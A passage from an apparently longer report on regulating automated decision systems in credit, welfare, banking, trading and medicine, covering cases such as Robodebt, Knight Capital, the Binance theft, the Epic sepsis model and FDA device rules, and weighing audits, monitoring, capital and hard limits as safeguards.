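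In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) recently changed this choice for credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau removed *disparate impact* from its lending regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lender could break the law with a neutral rule that had a much worse effect on one group. The change could matter for the postcode model above. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the law.

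### New York's bias audits

New York City requires measurements without setting a standard. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 30 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women, the *impact ratio* is 22/30, or 0.73. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

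*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Employers without an audit may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The paper calls this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a tool and so cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

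Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That may be because the tools are fair, but an employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private. The fine for doing so is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city relies on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Requiring a procedure does not guarantee that anyone follows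 it, so someone has to check compliance as well as the model.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more harm with a much simpler program. It began in 2015 and looked for overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the financial year 2010–11. Many benefits depend on a person's income in each two-week period, but the scheme often had only a yearly total from the tax office, which it divided evenly across the year.

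Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the $26,000 total makes it appear that the student earned $1,000 in every fortnight without work, so the government demands its money back. Recipients who disagreed had to find old payslips to disprove the debt, which reversed the burden of proof in the fifth premise.

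The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. It agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

Proofs about the software would probably not have prevented this. The same inputs gave the same result, the calculation needed no barred attribute, and a higher income never reduced a debt. Anyone could understand the averaging, so the method would also have been easy to explain. The fault was in the specification. If officials had required evidence that a person's income was too high in a particular fortnight, they would have seen that a yearly total cannot provide it. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten says the initial legal advice was already that the scheme was inconsistent with the legislation.

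Appeals did catch the fault. From 2016, the tribunal that reviews government decisions repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging. But according to The Canberra Times, the royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and carried on. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the head of the department's internal reviews had never read a 2017 ruling that such debts were legally unenforceable. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

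An appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt while the same rule kept creating others. Many people may also have paid because $2,000 was too little to justify a long dispute. Protecting them would have required a ruling that suspended the rule for everyone. Konrad and colleagues suggest recording how long appeals take and how they end. If the department had been required to publish such figures, its repeated losses would have been visible years earlier.

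### The right to a reason

People can appeal more effectively if they know why they lost. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons in an *adverse-action notice*. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that this requirement also applied to lenders using complex algorithms. A lender that could not identify the real reasons for a refusal could not lawfully use the model for that decision. In effect, the bureau required a procedural guarantee as a condition of deployment, but no proof of accuracy.

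The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on how specific the reasons must be (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from a statute and a regulation, which the withdrawal did not change. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But the bureau no longer officially states that complexity is no excuse, so lenders have more room to argue for vague reasons.

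European courts have moved towards a stronger right. In Germany, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rules on automated decisions can therefore apply to a credit agency even when another company sends the refusal.

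In February 2025 the same court considered the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of a credit assessment. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can inspect the material and decide how much to disclose. The judges in Loomis could have examined the COMPAS weights in a similar way without publishing them.

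The right under European data-protection rules mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so a loan decision may fall outside it if a loan officer seriously considers other evidence. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some systems it classes as high-risk.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

A more basic objection is that an institution can give a reason that did not produce the decision, as a human judge may have done in Loomis's case. At sentencing, the judge listed the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation, but at a later hearing he said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this, but nobody could test it, because the judge could not decide the case again as if he had never seen the assessment.

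Even though lenders can rerun a model, the main reason for denying an applicant credit may depend on how they calculate it. Suppose a simple credit score adds points for three factors, and an applicant needs 60 points but gets 40. US guidance allows lenders to compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and the two comparisons can give different main reasons.

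| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 24 |
| Time at address | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 20 | 18 |

This person loses the most points on income (15) when compared with all applicants, but on time at address (13) when compared with those who just passed. Neither reason is false, but a lender could pick the method that produces the less embarrassing one. In a neural network, the effect of each factor can also depend on the others, which gives the lender more choice. If a language model writes its own reasons, they may leave out information that affected the answer.

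A lender can make its reason for refusing a loan checkable by stating what would have changed the decision: "We would have approved this loan if your income had been $4,000 higher and everything else had stayed the same." A regulator with the approved model can raise the income by that amount and see whether the model approves the loan. This guarantee covers a single case, works even when the model is opaque, and gives the applicant a specific claim to dispute.

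A lender may correctly tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have got them the loan. That does not make income a good reason for the refusal, and other changes might also have worked. If the model also penalises certain postcodes, the applicant might have got the loan by living three streets away. A letter that mentions only income would be accurate but leave this out. The regulator could discover it by rerunning the application with a different postcode, but the applicant would have no reason to ask for this test.

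## Banking and trading

A lender that uses a model owes refused applicants a reason, but it also risks its own money, and indirectly its depositors', on the model's forecasts. Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide whom to lend to, what a security is worth and how much they could lose on a bad day. Nobody can prove that these forecasts are right, because there is no sound mathematical model of what borrowers and markets will do. Banks instead limit the risks that staff and software may take, hold capital in case the forecasts are wrong, and have experts review their models.

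Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion, expects to lose $20 million to defaults and charges enough interest to cover that. If it loses $50 million instead, its shareholders bear the other $30 million, and a bank with $80 million of capital can still repay every depositor. The maker of an insulin pump has no equivalent, because money cannot revive a patient. As long as total losses stay below the bank's capital, money can therefore put many financial errors right, which is one of the conditions for relying on monitoring.

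### The 2011 guidance on models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

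SR 11-7 described three kinds of checks. To assess a model's *conceptual soundness*, reviewers examine its design, assumptions and data. For a model of mortgage defaults, they might notice that all the data came from years when house prices were rising. *Ongoing monitoring* means checking that the bank still runs the model as intended and that changes in its customers or markets have not made the model unsuitable. In *outcomes analysis*, the bank compares forecasts with results, for example by checking whether about 3 per cent of loans with a forecast default risk of 3 per cent did default.

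Outcomes analysis alone can be badly misleading for mortgages. A million loans from one housing boom cover many borrowers but only one boom, so they provide almost no evidence about what happens when prices fall everywhere. A reviewer who asks where the data came from can find this weakness before any borrower defaults.

The guidance therefore also called for *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. These people often work for the bank, so a distrustful outsider cannot check their approval. However, a regulator's examiners can read the review and ask what the bank did about it.

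### The Basel backtest

Trading desks find out whether their forecasts were right much sooner than mortgage lenders do. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, used this quick feedback to link the capital a bank must hold to its model's record. Each day, the model forecasts the 99 per cent *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. A day with a bigger loss is an *exception*. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

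Under the 1996 rule, the bank's required capital was normally its average value at risk, calculated for a ten-day period, times a multiplier that rose with the number of exceptions. If each day is independent and the true chance of an exception is p, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up these probabilities gives the chance that a model ends the year in each of the Committee's three zones.

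| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Correct model (1% of days) | Wrong twice as often (2%) | Wrong five times as often (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 3 | 89% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 9 (yellow) | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% | 19% |
| 10 or more (red) | 4 | 0.03% | 3% | 81% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11 per cent of the time, while a model that is wrong at twice its stated rate stays in it about 44 per cent of the time. A year is too short to tell the two apart. Doing so would take about 800 trading days, or more than three years, by the method used earlier for the hospital's alarm.

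The Committee chose each multiplier to correct the forecast error suggested by the number of exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2 per cent. If daily losses follow a normal distribution, a forecast that losses exceed on 2 per cent of days is about 12 per cent too low, and multiplying it by 1.13 corrects it. The multiplier for five exceptions is therefore 3 × 1.13, or about 3.4.

On average, however, the penalty does not fully cancel the benefit of understating risk. If a correct forecast is $100 million, a bank that reports that figure must hold about $305 million on average, because bad luck sometimes puts it in the yellow zone. A bank that reports $88 million will have twice as many exceptions, but it must hold only about $293 million on average, because it escapes any penalty 44 per cent of the time. Regulators have a stronger deterrent against large errors, because they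 presume that a model in the red zone is faulty and can stop the bank from using it. The Committee's later standard also tests each trading desk separately, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year loses the right to use its own model to set its capital.

The count also leaves out the size of the losses, so a loss $1 above the forecast counts the same as one $1 billion above it. Exceptions tend to cluster in a crisis, often at many banks at once. A bank can have a good record for years and then need all its capital in the same month as its competitors.

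The argument for guarantees treats deployment as a yes-or-no decision, a difficulty that backtesting avoids. As evidence against a trading model grows, the bank has to hold more capital, and it risks losing permission to use the model only when the record is very poor. The regulator therefore does not have to decide whether the model is safe enough before the bank may use it. This works because results arrive every day and the harm is mostly financial.

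### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps conceptual soundness, monitoring, outcomes analysis and effective challenge, but gives banks more flexibility in how they carry them out. When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, reviewers may measure how interpretable the model is or compare it with other models. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank considers extra controls, such as limits on the model's use.

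The new guidance is explicitly not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The status of SR 11-7 was less clear. The American Banker opinion piece *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the agencies had issued it as guidance, but Congress's audit office had concluded that it was a rule.

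The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. That threshold makes sense if each bank builds its own models, because a small bank's mistake affects fewer people. But if a hundred banks with $10 billion each buy the same credit model, a fault in it could affect all of them, and together they hold $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve allows for some exceptions, such as smaller banks with unusually complex models. It also advises banks to validate products they buy, even when the seller keeps the code secret.

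SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine learning, so it applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to a language model that reads the same applications and recommends a decision. Banks must use their general risk management to choose controls for the language model.

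The exclusion is defensible because outcomes analysis works best when a model produces a number that the bank can later compare with a result, and an agent that answers customers' emails produces no such number. The writer in American Banker accepts that regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but sees a risk in not replacing it, because examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

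### Hard limits on trading

The definition of a "model" in SR 26-2 also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. Such software can lose money as fast as a model can. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because it made a mistake when updating its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges.

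A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but programmers had since moved the code that kept count. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of positions it did not want, and needed $400 million from investors within days to survive.

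No flaw in a trading strategy caused this loss, and better validation of Knight's forecasts would not have prevented it. A *pre-trade limit* could have stopped most of it. Before any order leaves the firm, a small program checks that

current exposure + unfilled orders + new order ≤ limit.

If the firm starts below the limit and every order has to pass this check, no sequence of orders can take it above the limit. Like the cut-off on the pump's doses, this check works even if the strategy is a neural network that nobody understands.

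The guarantee limits what the firm may buy or sell, but not how much it may lose. If a firm buys $2 million of shares, it can lose at most $2 million. If it sells borrowed shares for $2 million and has to buy them back later, its loss has no upper limit, because the price can keep rising. The check must use one count for the whole firm. If each of eight servers kept its own count against a limit of $2 million, they could build up a total position of $16 million.

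When Knight failed, a rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2010 already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The SEC found that the account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. Knight relied mainly on staff to watch a display of its positions after trades were made. The SEC fined the company $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. A regulator therefore has to check that a limit actually stops orders, which it can do by sending test orders above the limit.

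The European Union has more detailed rules. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to set maximum order values and volumes, and reject orders priced outside a set range. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. At that limit, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's old function had lost almost exactly this safeguard. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. They must also test their algorithms, but the limits still apply if the tests missed something.

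### AI agents and human review

AI agents that can make payments or place trades raise the same problem, which the OCC has begun to address. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, so the term is not limited to systems that surpass people.

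The OCC's framework for examiners has even less legal force than that guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks, which do not have to use it even to assess themselves. Its main value is that it shows banks what examiners may ask about.

The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on what would happen if the system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Knight's router illustrates how risky such a simple agent can be. A summary by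 the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible and which systems the AI has permission to use.

Controls may become stricter as the possible consequences become more serious. For higher-risk uses, a bank might test more rigorously and use more independent testers. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Monitoring alone will not be enough for the rare events, because a change in rare errors takes a long time to detect.

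The framework distinguishes a *human in the loop*, who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a *human on the loop*, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Both forms of control have practical limits. If an agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and a careful check takes one minute, the bank needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts to approve them all. Knight's router made an average of about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them individually. Knight's staff could intervene, but they made things worse. They believed the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to malfunction in the same way.

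Some senior regulators also have doubts about human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important than human review. This is plausible when a system acts faster than people can check it, or when reviewers have become used to agreeing with it.

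However, accountability works slowly. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system so badly that many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly. The threat of a fine gives managers a reason to install good controls, but it cannot stop a payment. An agent should therefore have hard limits as well as a named manager responsible for them.

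### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, partly by using one of its own AI tools. Constantin (2026) summarises the company's account in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June an engineer on Binance's digital wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected this and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a job at a fake company, interviewed him by video and sent him a coding test containing malware.

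On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to reach the systems of two wallet developers. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that the attackers found a token, a kind of digital pass, that let them install programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they installed a program that could send requests to the service that signs transactions. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

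Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element of the attack was the use of the victim's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission to install programs, and says that "none of it required a model". Binance's preliminary findings fit this view. A more accurate or better-behaved AI tool would probably not have prevented the theft, because the attackers had taken over an engineer's computer and could use whatever the engineer could.

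The theft also complicates the OCC's example. The risk of an internal tool for developers depends on everything an intruder could reach through it, even if the tool sounds as low-risk as help with drafting and is never meant to touch customers' money. Morrison Foerster notes that banks may treat an agent's permissions as part of their exposure to attack. Before giving an agent access to a system, a bank can assess what a thief could do with the same access, even if it knows nothing about how the model behaves.

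Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that the private keys controlling its wallets had leaked. The attackers did not need the keys once they could send requests to the service that used them. A valid signature showed that Binance's service had signed a transfer, but not that anyone at Binance had intended it. Similarly, a proof of which model ran does not show that the model's answer is right.

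A limit inside the signing service could have reduced the loss even if the attackers had taken over other systems. If the service had refused to sign transfers totalling more than $50 million in any hour unless two people approved them on separate devices, the attackers could have taken at most about $200 million in the almost four hours that the transfers continued. The limit would have to cover more than ordinary withdrawals. According to Radar Digital, the attackers also created authorisations that let them move assets outside Binance's normal withdrawal system, so suspending withdrawals did not stop them. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

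Such a limit can also delay withdrawals by honest customers. If they tried to withdraw a total of $1 billion in an hour, most would have to wait for two people to approve the transfers, and an exchange that delays withdrawals during a panic can look as if it has run out of money.

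## Healthcare

Medicine relies on measuring how well AI systems perform. It cannot hold capital against their mistakes, as a bank can, because money cannot make up for a missed cancer. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which decide by chance which patients get the new method, but most medical AI products reach patients on much weaker evidence. Proofs are rare, and they show that a device stays within set limits, not that its diagnoses are right.

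### What the US regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices sold in the United States, including software. A developer has to state the device's *intended use*, which covers what it does, for which patients and for which users. For example, the statement might be "flags possible strokes on adults' head scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first". The FDA's decision applies only to that use, so the statement works much like operating conditions.

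Most AI devices reach the market through a route known as 510(k), in which the developer shows that the new device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on sale. This means that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Tests on stored scans are often enough to show this. But small losses can add up when each new device is compared with the one before it. If reviewers accept a drop of 1 percentage point in the share of strokes detected each time, the fifth device after the original could detect a share 5 points lower than the original did.

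The FDA is more likely to require clinical data when a device is risky or the first of its kind. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to diagnose patients without a doctor interpreting the image. The developer had tested it on 900 people with diabetes against accuracy targets set in advance. It detected 87 per cent of those with eye disease serious enough to need a specialist and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

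Developers keep retraining their models, so they can also submit a *predetermined change control plan*. It lists the changes they intend to make and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA accepts the plan, developers can make those changes without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

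A change plan has to guard against versions that pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 retrained versions, none of them good enough, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway. If the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The plan could reduce this risk by requiring a final test on patients whose data the developer has never used.

Few AI medical devices have strong clinical evidence. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues examined the FDA's documents for 903 AI devices and found clinical performance studies for 505. Only 41 of those studies were prospective, meaning they followed new patients instead of using old records, and 12 were randomised. Evidence gathered after release is also scarce. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of the documents for 692 devices, in which only 62 devices (9.0 per cent) had a prospective post-market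 surveillance study.

The manufacturers of the other 630 devices may still monitor them without saying so in those documents. They must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But these reports are a poor way to find missed diagnoses, because the doctor may never learn that the software should have caught the disease.

### Decision support and language models

Some medical software needs no FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

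The FDA loosened its reading of these criteria in January 2026. It will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Software that advises patients or caregivers generally still counts as a device, according to CITI Program.

The exemption allows software to be used without trials if a doctor can see the reasons for its output. Regulators usually take the opposite approach to drugs, accepting one whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show that it works. The exemption is sensible when doctors have time to check the reasons, but the law does not require anyone to measure how often they do.

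MedTech Dive reports that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The FDA does not oversee consumer chatbots, even though many people ask them for medical advice. In August the agency published a discussion paper on generative devices that is neither draft nor final guidance, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments.

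The paper proposes ranking a device's risk by what it does, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Because nobody can test every possible conversation, it suggests assessing competence roughly as medical boards assess doctors, with benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that devices might be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice could decide whether a device passes. If a median doctor errs in 5 per cent of cases and a panel in 2 per cent, a device that errs in 4 per cent would do better than the median doctor but worse than the panel.

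The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, where companies can sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The exchange is reasonable only if the monitoring happens, and the review of 692 devices gives little reason to assume it will.

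Many generative devices would run on a model that another company owns and can change. Covington reports that the FDA wants ideas for detecting such updates, including contracts and technical controls. The proofs of computation described earlier could be one such control, since they show which model produced an output.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has some of the best evidence for any medical use of AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

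The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after the screening. The table gives the published percentages and approximate counts calculated from the rates and group sizes.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
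| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher, and the upper end of the interval fell just inside that limit. An 18 per cent increase over the comparison group's rate would mean about one extra interval cancer per 3,200 women.

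The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining difference may be chance, and some may be cancers that would otherwise have come to light years later, when they were harder to treat. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, who was treated unnecessarily. The share found at screening does not show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

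The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload by 44 per cent, according to earlier results from the trial, which matters where radiologists are scarce. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the AI can work alone.

Evidence this strong takes years to gather. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. A developer that updates its software every year would have replaced the tested version several times by then, and users would be relying partly on the assumption that each update is no worse.

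### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using an AI warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had adequately tested it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the system in 2018. The system gives each patient a score every 15 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about 18 per cent, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, which means about seven false alarms for every correct one. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

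Epic had reported much better performance, partly because it defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who objected that Epic's analysis identified sepsis from billing codes alone, though without calling the analysis wrong. This is a failure of validation, because a model can accurately predict which patients will later have a sepsis code on their bill without alerting doctors in time to those who are becoming ill.

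Staff noticed another problem before any published study reported it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 patient arrived, nurses complained of more alerts than they could keep up with, and the hospital paused them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate, or there may have been more very sick patients.

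Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It outperformed the original at all four health systems, but its results varied widely. For the comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed.

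| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients with no usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected. The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one (last row). At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases, so catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching only about 42 per cent of all cases.

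The way researchers count predictions also changes how good the model looks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compared two ways of counting using AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random case with sepsis above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The second version scored 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when judged on each prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who has to respond to each alert experiences performance closer to the per-prediction score.

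By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original, even though poor results for it had been published. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives, so they have shown that it predicts better but not yet that it improves patients' health.

These results also bear on who should be responsible for testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for their products' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers know their models best, and should at least have to prove that a model works somewhere. But they can't tell from their own data how it will perform in a hospital with different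 patients and slower blood tests. Hospitals need to test it locally, and developers could be required to pay for that.

### Limits that a device can guarantee

Medical engineers learned the value of hard limits from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically blocked a dangerous beam, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. An earlier model had some of the same software faults, but its interlocks kept them from causing any known harm.

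Modern hospital infusion pumps often store a maximum rate for each drug, which a nurse cannot override if the hospital makes it a hard limit. The same limit would apply to an AI that set the rate. But a single limit for all patients has to be high enough for those who need the most. A daily insulin limit of 100 units might suit an adult who needs 80, but it would allow ten times the right amount for a child who needs 10. A limit calculated from body weight is safer if the weight is correct, but it more than doubles if someone enters a weight in pounds as kilograms.

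Several commercial insulin pumps stop delivery when glucose is low or falling towards a low level. Engineers can guarantee that the pump stops when predicted glucose falls below a set threshold, but not that the patient avoids low glucose, because insulin already delivered keeps working.

A device can also be designed not to act outside its operating conditions. IDx-DR, for example, rejects images that are too poor to read. Epic considers its second model's first-hour scores too variable to use for patients without a blood count, so a hospital could program its system to hide those scores. Such limits are easy to guarantee when software can measure the condition, such as a patient's age or a missing test. They don't work for conditions that nobody records, such as a recent ten-kilometre run. Withholding a result also helps only if someone else then takes care of the patient. Michigan's sepsis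 patients without a usable score still needed a doctor to notice that they were ill.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The state waived its usual rules for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew a drug. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

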